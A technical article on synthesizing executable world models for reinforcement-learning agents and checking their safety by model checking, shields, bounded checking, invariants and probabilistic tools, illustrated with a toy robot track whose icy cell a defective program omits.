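# Model checking and shielding agents with synthesized world models

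## Programs that predict an environment, and what it means to check them

A synthesized world model is a program that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state. A language model or some other search method writes the program automatically. For decades, engineers have used models of this general kind to show that a circuit or a communication protocol never enters a forbidden state. Automatic synthesis extends the approach to artificial agents in environments that nobody has modelled by hand, but the synthesized program may describe the environment wrongly.

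### Agents, environments and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, a description of everything that affects what happens next, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, a change called a *transition*, and returns a number called the reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each state, to increase the total reward.

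Nothing in this procedure prevents the agent from taking harmful actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has to try actions to learn their consequences, and some of those actions will be harmful. Trainers can penalize unsafe actions, but this does not guarantee that the agent will always avoid them, even after training.

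The standard mathematical description of such an environment is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R), up to notation. S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, A a finite set of actions and R the reward function. The transition function P gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If it chooses "north" in cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it into cell 5B, where there is a building. Whether the drone can hit a building depends on the states, the actions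 and P, while R affects only the agent's incentive to fly there.

### A track with one icy cell

A much smaller environment illustrates these terms. A robot starts in cell 0 of a track with cells numbered 0 to 5. Cell 5 is a drop, which is unsafe and impossible to leave. The robot can move left, move right or wait, but moving left from cell 0 has no effect. Cell 3 is icy, so a robot that moves right from it slides past cell 4 into the drop.

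```python
START, DROP = 0, 5
ACTIONS = ["left", "right", "wait"]

def step(cell, action):
    if cell == DROP:                            # nothing leaves the drop
        return DROP
    if action == "left":
        return max(cell - 1, 0)                 # no effect in cell 0
    if action == "right":
        return DROP if cell == 3 else cell + 1  # ice in cell 3
    return cell                                 # wait
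```

This environment is deterministic, so P puts probability 1 on a single next cell for each cell and action. The function `step` therefore specifies P completely. With six cells and three actions, `step` is equivalent to a table of eighteen entries.

Suppose a language model writes the program from a description of the track that never mentions ice. The result would probably be the same code with one line changed, so that the function returns `cell + 1` for "right". This defective program agrees with the true track on seventeen of the eighteen entries. The exception is "right" in cell 3, where the program predicts cell 4 but the real robot ends up in cell 5.

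The robot also needs a policy. Say its job is to inspect the edge of the drop, and its designers tell it to go right to cell 4 and then wait:

```python
def policy(cell):
    return "right" if cell < 4 else "wait"
```

This would seem reasonable to anyone who planned with the defective program, but the policy selects "right" in cell 3, the one entry that the program gets wrong.

### What a synthesized model contains

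The toy track's true environment is itself a short function, so comparing it with the defective program takes a minute. Most real environments come without source code, so the program is a reconstruction. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the rules of a game and some recorded play into Python functions for the state transition, the legal moves and the end of the game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) specifies such a program by five functions: `initial_state`, `legal_actions`, `apply_action`, `is_terminal` and `returns`. In the track code, `START`, `ACTIONS` and `step` correspond to `initial_state`, `legal_actions` and `apply_action`, and the test for `DROP` corresponds roughly to `is_terminal`. The fifth function, `returns`, scores a finished game and doesn't affect safety here.

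The language model then writes the world model instead of acting as one, a distinction Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for language-model agents. Running the code produces the transitions, and the same inputs always give the same outputs. This consistency matters over long sequences, where one wrong prediction spoils all the later ones. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the synthesized code matched a reference simulator at every step of a twenty-step sequence. A language model that predicted each next state directly made its first mistake at step 2.3 on average and never completed a sequence without error.

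The comparison does favour code, because the experiment used worlds whose rules had already been declared. Li and colleagues recommend code where transitions are fixed and can be written as a program, as in games, software interfaces and application menus. For everyday common sense and unusual parts of the web, they see no alternative to using a language model to predict what happens. The discussion of checking programs that follows applies to environments with fixed rules that can be written as code.

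### Safety properties and model checking

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, it often takes the form G¬bad, which means that "bad" is false at every moment. More generally, Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety property as a requirement for which every violating sequence of events has a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. "The robot never enters cell 5" is a safety property because the violation is complete at the moment of entry. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because the drone might still arrive after any finite delay. Such requirements are called liveness properties and need other methods.

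Some safety properties depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A standard construction adds the necessary memory to the state (for the valve, a timer), so that violating the property means entering an unsafe state. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of permitted actions can lead to it from a starting state. Checking a safety property therefore means finding out whether any unsafe state is reachable.

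*Model checking* is an automatic procedure that systematically checks whether a formal property holds for a finite-state model (Katoen, *Introduction*, course lecture, 2007). If the property fails, most model checkers also produce a *counterexample trace*, the sequence of states and actions that leads to the violation. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who received the 2007 Turing Award for inventing the method, say in their award lecture, *Model Checking*, that the value of these traces is hard to overestimate and that some people run model checkers only to get them.

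An example in Katoen's lecture shows why exhaustive search is worthwhile. Three processes share a variable *x*, which should stay between 0 and 200. One adds 1 whenever *x* is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever *x* is above 0, and a third resets *x* to 0 when it equals 200. The model checker SPIN finds a counterexample. When *x* is 200, the subtracting process checks that *x* is positive, but before it subtracts, the resetting process sets *x* to 0. The subtraction then changes *x* to −1. A test run would expose the bug only if the steps happened in exactly that order, whereas the model checker goes through the possible orders systematically.

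The number of states limits what model checking can handle. A counter with *n* bits has 2ⁿ states, and *n* independent processes with *m* states each can have mⁿ. Clarke and colleagues estimate that plain enumeration is practical up to about a million states. Compact symbolic encodings handle far more states when the system has a regular structure, but in the worst case the exponential growth is unavoidable. The track has only six states, well below these limits.

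### Why a neural predictor is harder to check

Many world models in reinforcement learning are neural networks that represent the state as a list of learned numbers. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) contrasts these opaque simulators with a Python codebase that an agent can run, test and edit. The difference also matters for safety analysis. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the basic problem of verifying a network as deciding whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. This problem is NP-hard, and the computation required by exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Faster methods compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain every output, but the bounds may be too loose to show whether a forbidden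 output is possible.

The survey covers networks that serve as policies, but the hardness comes from the network's structure, so it also applies to networks that predict the environment. A predictor also has to take its own output as its next input many times, and loose bounds get looser as this repeats. For a finite program, the corresponding task is to call `step` on each state and action and record the result.

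The check is easy because the program has a finite set of distinct states and an exact rule for moving between them. Synthesized programs often have this form, but the advantage doesn't come from Python itself. A neural network whose only inputs were six cells and three actions would be just as easy to tabulate, and a program over continuous positions and speeds loses much of the advantage. An engineer can also read a synthesized program's line about ice and judge whether it is right. Inspection helps much less when that line is missing, because nothing in the defective program indicates that cell 3 is special, and only someone who already suspects ice would notice the gap.

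### Shields

Model checking happens before the agent acts, whereas a *shield* runs while the agent acts and blocks or replaces any action that, according to the model, could lead to an unsafe state. Könighofer and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. In both cases, the shield is supposed to interfere as little as possible.

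A shield must check more than whether the next state is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake well before the edge, while it can still stop. The shield must therefore keep the system in states from which some choice of actions can avoid unsafe states for as long as required. These states form the *safe region*, which an algorithm can compute for a finite model by working backwards from the unsafe states.

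### Three questions about one program

Someone who calls a synthesized model "safe" could mean any of three things.

The narrowest question is whether the agent in the program ever enters an unsafe state if it follows one given policy from the start. Marzari and colleagues require that, from every state in a set of starting states, the state *s*ₜ lies outside the unsafe set at every time *t*. On the track, this means running the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait" through `step` and checking whether the agent ever reaches cell 5. The answer no longer applies if further training changes the policy.

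A much stronger requirement is safety under every permitted action. The check then assumes no particular policy and covers every sequence in which the robot might go left, go right or wait. A program that passes is safe for any agent, including one that is still learning and acts at random. Few interesting environments pass unmodified, because an unrestricted agent can usually do damage. A shield removes actions from the permitted set until all the remaining ones are safe in the model.

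Given enough time and memory, model checking can answer the policy question and the every-action question for a finite program. It cannot determine whether the program matches the true environment, because its only inputs are the program and the property. However long a model checker runs on the defective program, its computation never includes ice. Katoen makes the general point that verification of this kind can only be as good as the model it starts from.

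In his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis calls a model faithful if a checkable relation ties it to the real system, so that whatever holds of the model also holds of the system. Hardware engineers can achieve this fairly directly by generating the model from the circuit's own description, but a robot on an unfamiliar track has no such description. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that the model be conservative with respect to the real environment, which is weaker than an exact match. A conservative model includes everything the environment can do and may include more. The defective program makes the dangerous error of leaving out real behaviour, the slide from cell 3 to cell 5.

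Papers on code world models often call a program "verified" when nobody has run a model checker on it. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, the word means that the code parses with the required signature and runs in a sandbox without breaking the world's declared invariants. A second language model may also review the code against the rules. Aguilar Martín uses "verification" to mean agreement with a sample of recorded transitions, and calls what can still go wrong afterwards the "verified-vs-correct gap". These are acceptance tests. Unlike model checking, they test whether the program matches the true environment, but only where someone has written down a rule or taken a sample.

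### From the program to the guarantee

The first step is to obtain the program from written rules, recorded data or a trained neural network. A model checker then decides whether the program has the safety property, and a search through the program finds specific routes to dangerous states, which engineers can try to confirm in the true environment. The shield also comes from this program. The remaining questions are how much an acceptance test reveals about the program's errors, how far those errors weaken the guarantee, and whether the agent can detect and repair them while it operates. *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026), a lecture on how shields are made, starts from the assumption that an accurate world model is already available.

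## Obtaining an executable model from rules, data or a neural network

The usual way to obtain a model automatically is a loop in which a language model writes a program, a test harness compares the program's predictions with known behaviour, and the language model fixes any mismatches. The known behaviour can come from written rules, recordings of the true environment, or a neural network that already predicts the environment.

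### The synthesis and repair loop

Before the loop starts, an engineer decides which functions the program must supply. Lehrach and colleagues use the interface of OpenSpiel, a library of game environments, which also covers rewards and what each player can see. A safety check mainly needs the initial state, legal actions, next state and termination, and an error in any of these can hide a danger. The defective track program gets a next state wrong. A program that left "right" out of its legal actions would be no better, because a model checker never tries a move that the program doesn't list. If the program ends an episode too early, the checker never reaches the states that would have followed.

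The prompt contains this interface, a description of the environment and usually some *trajectories*, or recorded sequences of states, actions and outcomes. Lehrach and colleagues record five complete games played by random players. Dainese, Merler and colleagues, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), collect ten trajectories for most of their environments, five from random actions and five from somewhat better play. They don't try to cover as many states as possible, so a rare accident appears in the data only by chance.

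The harness then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated process with a time limit, so that faulty code can't hang the system or damage files. Each recorded transition becomes a unit test. The harness loads the recorded state, applies the recorded action and compares the result with what really happened. Dainese and colleagues summarize the results over N transitions in one accuracy score:

```
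A = (1/N) · Σ (m_state + m_reward + m_end) / 3
```

Each *m* covers one of three predictions (the next state, the reward or whether the episode has ended) and is 1 if the program gets it right and 0 otherwise. A program that gets every reward and ending right but every next state wrong still scores 2/3. An intermediate score is therefore of little use for safety analysis without knowing which predictions failed.

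If a test fails, the harness sends the mismatch or error message back to the language model, which writes a new version. Lehrach and colleagues tried this both in a single long conversation and with a tree of versions. In the tree method, Thompson sampling, a randomized selection rule, is used to pick the next version to repair, favouring those that are accurate or have had few repairs. Both methods worked well on games without hidden information, and the team preferred the tree for harder games because it can return to an earlier version.

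The loop stops when every test passes or the budget runs out. Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, took 4.4 calls to the language model on average, and Hand of war, a newly invented card game, took 144. On gin rummy the loop used all 500 calls, and roughly a fifth of the training tests still failed. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's multi-stage scoring is the cause. In the system of Dainese and colleagues, a loop that runs out of budget still returns its best program, so anyone who plans to verify such a program should first find out why the loop stopped.

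### From grid worlds to card games

Early versions of the method were applied to environments without chance or hidden information. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a Python model while it explores grid worlds and simple planning tasks. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), a later paper that uses WorldCoder for comparison, the agent stores its transitions and normally revises the code until the code accounts for all of them. The program must describe a deterministic environment.

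Tang and colleagues also require the program to be optimistic about the reward that the agent can achieve. This helps exploration, because the agent tests the route that the program predicts will lead to reward. For safety, optimism seems to be the wrong bias. When several programs fit the data, a cautious engineer would want the one in which more accidents are possible rather than the one that predicts more reward.

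Dainese and colleagues developed GIF-MCTS at about the same time. It learns from a fixed set of recordings and writes code using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree holds the beginning of a program. From there the language model can continue it, improve a complete program after seeing a wrong prediction, or fix one that crashes. They tested the method on 18 environments, some of which simulate robots with continuous positions and speeds. They too assume that the environment is deterministic and that the agent sees the full state.

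Lehrach and colleagues drop both assumptions. They treat dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra player called "chance". The program lists the probabilities of these moves, so its other functions can stay deterministic. To handle hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that guesses a history of play consistent with what one player has seen.

The guess is much easier to test if the recordings reveal the hidden cards after the game. In Bargaining, guesses on new games always reproduced the player's observations when the recordings included hidden information, but did so only 67% of the time when they didn't. Without that information, the language model also has to invent the hidden part of the state, and many different versions could fit the same observations. This makes it hard to state a safety property about a hidden variable, because nothing ensures that the program's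 variable corresponds to the real one.

### Programs from written rules

Synthesis works best when somebody can write the rules down completely. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* tests this with OpenWorld, a software framework in which the user declares a world's variables, actions and rules in plain language. The user also declares invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. A language model writes the transition function. Six of the eleven authors, including the first, work at Quome, Inc., which publishes the framework. The main comparisons below use small worlds that the authors wrote themselves.

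The main test of accuracy used three worlds: a software team's work sprint, a shared orchard and a triage queue. A language model with seven billion parameters wrote a program for each world from its rules, and each program was compared with a correct, handwritten simulator on eight scripts of twenty actions. The programs matched the simulators exactly in all 24 runs, while the language model's own step-by-step predictions did so in none.

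Those 24 runs test only three programs, because the language model wrote one per world. They provide much more evidence about what happens once a program is right than about how often synthesis succeeds. A separate experiment, in which the same model synthesized fifteen programs, provides better evidence about the success rate. The acceptance gate passed all fifteen, but they correctly predicted an average of 98% of a set of probe transitions, so at least one program contained an error.

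Another experiment tested whether accurate predictions lead to better decisions. In the sprint world, a planner looked three moves ahead in the synthesized program and carried out the best action in the true simulator. The score after twelve steps was the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the accumulated technical debt. The planner scored 7.5, the same as when it planned with the true simulator. A simple fixed rule scored 5.0, random actions scored 3.8, and planning with the language model's own predictions scored 0.0.

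The 0.0 score needs to be interpreted with care because the language model made predictions so slowly that the planner looked only two moves ahead. Even then, an episode took 86 seconds instead of 0.03. Also, whenever a reply didn't parse as a state, the code treated the action as having no effect. The score therefore reflects both wrong predictions and badly formatted ones, and the experiment did not record how many of each there were.

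Tests with a weaker language model showed that the acceptance gate can accept incorrect programs. The gate checks only that the code runs and keeps the invariants on a set of test states. According to the paper's list of contributions, it accepted every program from a three-billion-parameter model, although none was correct on every branch of the rules. The paper's tables give only averages for this model. Accepted programs got 87% of the probes right in one experiment and 65% in another, which used a more random setting. The gate could not distinguish these partly correct programs from fully correct ones because an invariant such as "no count falls below zero" holds whether or not the program calculates debt properly.

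In the more random setting, repair raised the acceptance rate from 62% to 100%, but the accuracy of accepted programs rose only from 62% to 65%. Repair of this kind mostly helps programs pass the acceptance test. A test that doesn't check programs against the rules can't enforce those rules.

Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew. Programs from the seven-billion-parameter model got every probe right with four interacting rules, but accuracy dropped to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, so a larger one could probably handle more rules, though the paper does not test how many. It suggests having the model write the rules separately and combining the results.

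One easy check is to synthesize the program several times and look for disagreements. In an experiment with 30 programs, the majority answer was always correct, so every error showed up as a disagreement. The check fails when all the programs share a misreading. It would also fail on the icy track, because every program written from a description that doesn't mention ice would leave it out.

### Programs from recorded transitions

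Often nobody can write the rules down, so the language model has to infer them from recordings. OpenWorld repeated the sprint experiment but gave the model no rules, only up to 1,000 transitions recorded from random play. The resulting programs got 43% of the probes right, compared with 100% for programs from written rules. A small neural network with the same data got 40%, but fell to zero when the quantities were ten times larger, while the programs stayed at 43%.

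Larger language models didn't close the gap. A model with thirty billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but got only 33% of the probes right. The paper attributes this failure to the data. In the sprint world, shipping a feature adds bugs equal to a quarter of the current debt, rounded down, so debt has no visible effect until it reaches four. Random play rarely builds up enough debt to show exactly how the rule works, so the data are consistent with several rules and no model can identify the right one from them.

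A further experiment started with 108 candidate rules and eliminated each one as soon as an observed transition contradicted it. An agent that picked actions to split the remaining candidates found the right rule after 11.2 transitions on average. Random play took 14.7 and never found two of the five hidden rules.

The most informative action may be the dangerous one. To learn about the ice from experience, the robot has to move right from cell 3, which sends it into the drop. A trainer can accept that in a video game or with a cheap robot. In other settings, the recordings will tend to lack the transitions that matter most for a safety check.

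Hidden variables make it even harder to infer a model from recordings. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes programs for Atari games, where identical screens can hide different internal states. It selects transitions in which something unusual happens, such as an object appearing or the player touching a rope, and adds a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout. On Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, the program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action in 48.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for an earlier program-based method in the same test set-up.

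That is a large improvement, but the program still gets the player's position wrong about half the time, and the measure doesn't include the enemies' positions. Dong and colleagues also tried a repair loop but left it out of their planning experiments because its gains were inconsistent. A model checker could run on a program like this, but the results would mean very little.

### Programs from a neural world model

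A neural network that already predicts the environment can replace the recordings. The harness sends the network a state and an action, records the predicted next state and uses the results as unit tests for the program. This is a form of *distillation*, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another. Queries take little compute, and querying the network about moving right from cell 3 can't damage the robot. On the track, the harness could query all eighteen pairs of cell and action.

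The resulting program describes what the network predicts. Suppose no robot in the training recordings ever moved right from cell 3, and the network wrongly predicts that this move leads to cell 4. A faithful program reproduces the mistake. If a model checker then approves the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait", its result holds only for the network's predictions, and the real robot still falls when it follows the policy.

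Such a check is still useful as an audit of the network. An agent that plans with the network acts on its predictions, and an engineer who knows about the ice can see in the program that the network does not account for it. But the verdict can be wrong about the real robot if the program differs from the network or the network differs from the track.

A harness can query a neural network about any state, including states where its predictions are unreliable. In the OpenWorld experiments, a small network trained on 10,000 sprint transitions got half of the ordinary probes right and none of those with quantities ten times larger. A harness that queried it far from its training data would collect confident but wrong answers, and the language model would either turn them into code or fail to find a rule. Somebody also has to translate the network's learned numbers into named variables before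 a statement like "the robot is in cell 5" has a meaning.

The synthesis systems described so far build their programs from rules or from transitions in the target environment, so none of them is an example of distilling a neural world model and then formally verifying the result. "Distillation" also has another meaning in this literature. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions follow-up work to Lehrach and colleagues that transfers the skill of writing world models into smaller language models. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, can produce the program in place of a language model.

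### Whether agents need the program for their own work

Writing and maintaining a program takes effort, so it matters whether agents would write one without a safety requirement. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark gives no instructions, so the agent has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing.

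One version was only required to keep a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain an executable model and planning code, and a third was also prompted to simplify that model. The most demanding version had to use a fixed program interface and was told to replay all its recorded actions through the model. The model had to reproduce every cell of the 64 × 64 screen after each action. The scores below combine levels completed with efficiency relative to first-time human players, with a maximum of 100.

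| Language model and reasoning effort | Description only | Executable model | With simplification | With simplification and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The executable model alone lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with replay always scored highest, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with only a description. A better language model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the choice of version.

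In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the description-only agent completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0. The agent with replay scored 98.8 and used more than three times as many tokens.

Every version had Python and could write throwaway scripts, so the comparison is not between code and no code. Rodionov ran each configuration once per game, and some of the language models were released after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games. The replay version also received templates and testing tools along with its instructions, so the higher scores can't be attributed to replay alone.

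Even so, the results suggest that a strong agent can play well without a lasting executable model. A developer who cares only about performance may decide that the program doesn't justify the tokens it uses. The main reason to require one is then that a model checker needs it. Rodionov measured game scores, not whether anyone could verify the resulting programs, and a program that helps an agent win may still be hard to check.

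### Writing the program so that a model checker can use it

Hidden state causes the most trouble. Suppose that the ice in cell 3 becomes slippery only after the robot has crossed it twice, and the language model writes this:

```python
passes = 0                                  # not part of the state

def step(cell, action):
    global passes
    if cell == 3 and action == "right":
        passes += 1
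        return DROP if passes > 2 else 4    # third crossing slips
    ...                                     # other moves as before
```

A model checker calls `step(3, "right")` once, records cell 4 and never tries that pair again, so it misses the slide. As with the valve's timer, the fix is to add the counter to the state. Each state is then a cell and a count of earlier crossings, capped at 2 because further crossings change nothing. This gives 6 × 3 = 18 states, and the checker can visit them all. Dainese and colleagues have the language model write a Python class that keeps the state in an object's attributes. A checker can use such a class if it can copy and restore the whole object and no relevant variable is stored elsewhere.

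The variables should also take finitely many values, at least in the reachable states. The sprint program printed in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* uses ordinary Python integers, which have no upper limit, but its reachable states are finite because only shipping adds debt or bugs, and each shipment uses one item from a backlog that never grows. A team with ten items can ship at most ten times. If another action added items to the backlog, the numbers could grow forever and plain enumeration would never finish. The engineer would then have to cap the variables or use a method that handles whole ranges of values at once.

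Loops need a limit for a similar reason. A badly written `while` loop can run forever on a state that the acceptance test did not cover, though a `for` loop over a fixed list always ends. A time limit stops the call but leaves the checker without a next state, so the cautious response is to treat that transition as possibly unsafe.

The program must represent randomness explicitly for the checker to cover every outcome. Lehrach and colleagues use a "chance" player, for which the program lists each possible outcome with its probability, so the checker can follow them all. OpenWorld instead stores a random seed in the state, which makes runs repeatable. On a queue with a 30% chance of a new arrival, its accepted programs matched that rate to within 1.2 percentage points. But each seed gives the checker only one sequence of random outcomes, and including every seed would vastly increase the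 number of states. A program that calls a random number generator without a stored seed is worse, since the checker records only the outcome that happened to come up.

An engineer can put all these requirements into the prompt, and the harness can test for some of them. Calling `step` twice with the same input and comparing the results will often expose unseeded randomness. It would not expose the hidden counter above, because the first two calls agree and only the third differs. The harness could catch that counter by scanning the code to enforce a rule against global variables.

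## Checking safety properties of the program

A model checker needs the starting states, the unsafe states, and the possible transitions between states. Logicians write these as conditions Init(*s*) and Bad(*s*) and a relation T(*s*, *s*′), which is true when the system can move from *s* to *s*′ in one step. In the track program, `START` gives Init and `step` gives T. An engineer adds Bad, which here is "the cell is 5".

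A checker can obtain T by running `step` and recording the results. Alternatively, a translator can turn the source code into a logical formula that a solver analyses without running the program. Under the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait", the correct and defective track programs translate to these two formulas, where *c* is the current cell and *c*′ the next:

```
correct:    (c < 3 and c' = c + 1) or (c = 3 and c' = 5) or (c ≥ 4 and c' = c)
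defective:  (c < 4 and c' = c + 1) or (c ≥ 4 and c' = c)
```

### Enumerating the reachable states

The most direct method runs the program on every state it can reach. The checker begins with the set R₀ of starting states and keeps adding successors:

```
R(i+1) = R(i) ∪ { s' : T(s, s') for some s in R(i) }
```

It stops when a round adds nothing new. The program has the safety property exactly when the final set contains no unsafe state. A basic version takes about a dozen lines:

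```python
def check(step, start, choices, unsafe):
    seen, queue = {start}, [start]
    while queue:
        state = queue.pop(0)
        if unsafe(state):
            return "violation", state
        for action in choices(state):
            nxt = step(state, action)
            if nxt not in seen:
                seen.add(nxt)
                queue.append(nxt)
    return "safe", seen
```

The function `choices` lists the actions to try in each state. The check covers a single policy if `choices` returns only that policy's action, or every agent if it returns all permitted actions. A practical checker also stores each state's predecessor so it can return a full counterexample trace.

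Running the check on the track with the policy gives these positions:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The defective program visits cells 0 to 4 and then stays in cell 4, so the checker certifies it as safe. The correct program reaches the drop on the fourth step, so the checker reports a violation. Each verdict is correct for the program checked, but the first is wrong for the robot, which will fall if its designers rely on the certificate.

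Enumeration executes the same Python code that the agent uses for planning, so it needs no translation. To prove safety, it must visit every reachable state, so the set of reachable states must be finite and fit in memory.

### Unrolling the program for *k* steps

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. It makes *k* + 1 copies of the state variables and links them with *k* copies of the transition formula. The result goes to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe the general construction, which the model checker NuSMV implements. For a safety property it amounts to:

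```
Init(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ ... ∧ T(s(k-1),sk) ∧ (Bad(s0) ∨ ... ∨ Bad(sk))
```

If the solver finds values, they form a counterexample trace. If it shows that none exist, the program has no violation within *k* steps.

On the correct track program with *k* = 3, the formula allows only the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, and the solver finds no violation. With *k* = 4, it finds the violating path 0, 1, 2, 3, 5. An engineer who stopped at three steps would have missed the fall even with a perfect model. A bounded check proves safety only if *k* is large enough to cover every reachable state. Five steps are enough for six cells, because a shortest path never visits a cell twice, but for a large program a sufficient bound may be unknown or too large to check in practice.

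The solver handles many possibilities at once instead of enumerating them. If the robot may take any action, the actions become unknowns in the formula, and the checker doesn't have to list all 3*ᵏ* sequences. Loops inside `step` also need unrolling, so they need their own bound. Tools of this kind exist for ordinary Python, including *ESBMC-Python* (2024).

### Proving safety with an inductive invariant

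An inductive invariant is a condition φ that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes all unsafe states:

```
Init(s) ⇒ φ(s)
φ(s) ∧ T(s, s') ⇒ φ(s')
φ(s) ⇒ ¬Bad(s)
```

The first two conditions imply that φ holds however long the system runs. For the defective program under the policy, "the cell is at most 4" meets all three conditions. For the correct program, it fails the second, because cell 3 satisfies φ but its successor, cell 5, does not. No other invariant works for the correct program, because it would have to hold in every reachable state, including cell 5.

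A true safety property may fail the second condition. Suppose the robot moves right everywhere except in cell 2, where it waits. The robot is safe because it never gets past cell 2. But "the cell is not 5" is not inductive, because a robot in cell 3 would satisfy it and then move into the drop. The proof needs the stronger condition "the cell is at most 2". Finding such a condition is usually the hard part, and failing to find one doesn't show that the program is unsafe.

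A solver can check a proposed invariant regardless of where it came from, so a language model could suggest invariants without weakening the proof. A bad suggestion would fail one of the three tests.

Invariants also work when there are infinitely many states. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, balance a pendulum whose state is its angle η and angular velocity ω. Both start between −20 and 20 degrees (per second, for the velocity), and the state is unsafe if either reaches 90 in size. A short program, −12.05η − 5.87ω, sets the control action. The solver then searches for a polynomial E, called a barrier certificate, with these properties:

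```
E(s) > 0            for every unsafe state
E(s) ≤ 0            for every starting state
E(s') - E(s) ≤ 0    for every step from s to s'
```

E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the pendulum can never enter the unsafe region, where E is positive. The synthesized program here is the controller, and the researchers supply the equations of motion. They approximate these equations by replacing non-polynomial terms with Taylor expansions and advancing time in discrete steps. The proof therefore applies to the approximated pendulum, and a real one may differ slightly.

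### Computing the probability of an accident

If the environment is random, "never" may be too much to ask. Probabilistic model checking computes how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state. Once a policy π selects every action, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance remains, as Gross et al. (2026) explain in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. The probability *x*(*s*) of an accident from state *s* then satisfies:

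```
x(s) = 1                               if s is unsafe
x(s) = 0                               if no unsafe state is reachable from s
x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s') · x(s')         otherwise (sum over s')
```

The checker covers every policy by replacing the last line with the maximum over permitted actions. A typical requirement is P≤0.01 [F bad], which means the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%.

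PRISM and Storm are the standard tools. PRISM has its own modelling language, in which each command consists of a condition, an arrow and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. Suppose the ice in cell 3 makes the robot slip only one time in ten:

```
mdp
module track
  cell : [0..5] init 0;
  [left]  cell<5 -> (cell'=max(cell-1,0));
  [right] cell<3 -> (cell'=cell+1);
  [right] cell=3 -> 0.9:(cell'=4) + 0.1:(cell'=5);
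  [right] cell=4 -> (cell'=5);
  [wait]  true   -> (cell'=cell);
endmodule
```

Under the policy "go right to cell 4, then wait", the robot crosses the ice once, so the probability of an accident is 10%. If it patrols back and forth between cells 3 and 4, the probability rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, after ten crossings, and to 100% if the patrol never ends. An accident probability therefore needs a time horizon to be interpretable. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the horizon in its definition, which takes the minimum probability of a property within *h* steps over all policies. For the property "no accident", that minimum is the worst case.

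The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the program. If the synthesized model gave the ice a slip rate of 1%, Storm would compute 0.01 for the single crossing. The tools also need a finite model. They commonly solve the equations by repeated approximation, so the results may be slightly off.

### Including a neural policy

For a finite model, a checker can include a neural policy without analysing the network's internal structure. It runs the network once in each reachable state, records the action and adds the resulting transitions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the tool COOL-MC to do this for a small network whose weights a language model writes directly. COOL-MC builds the Markov chain that the network induces, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of meeting the requirement. The language model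 then edits the weights, and after a fixed number of rounds the system returns the best network that Storm has verified.

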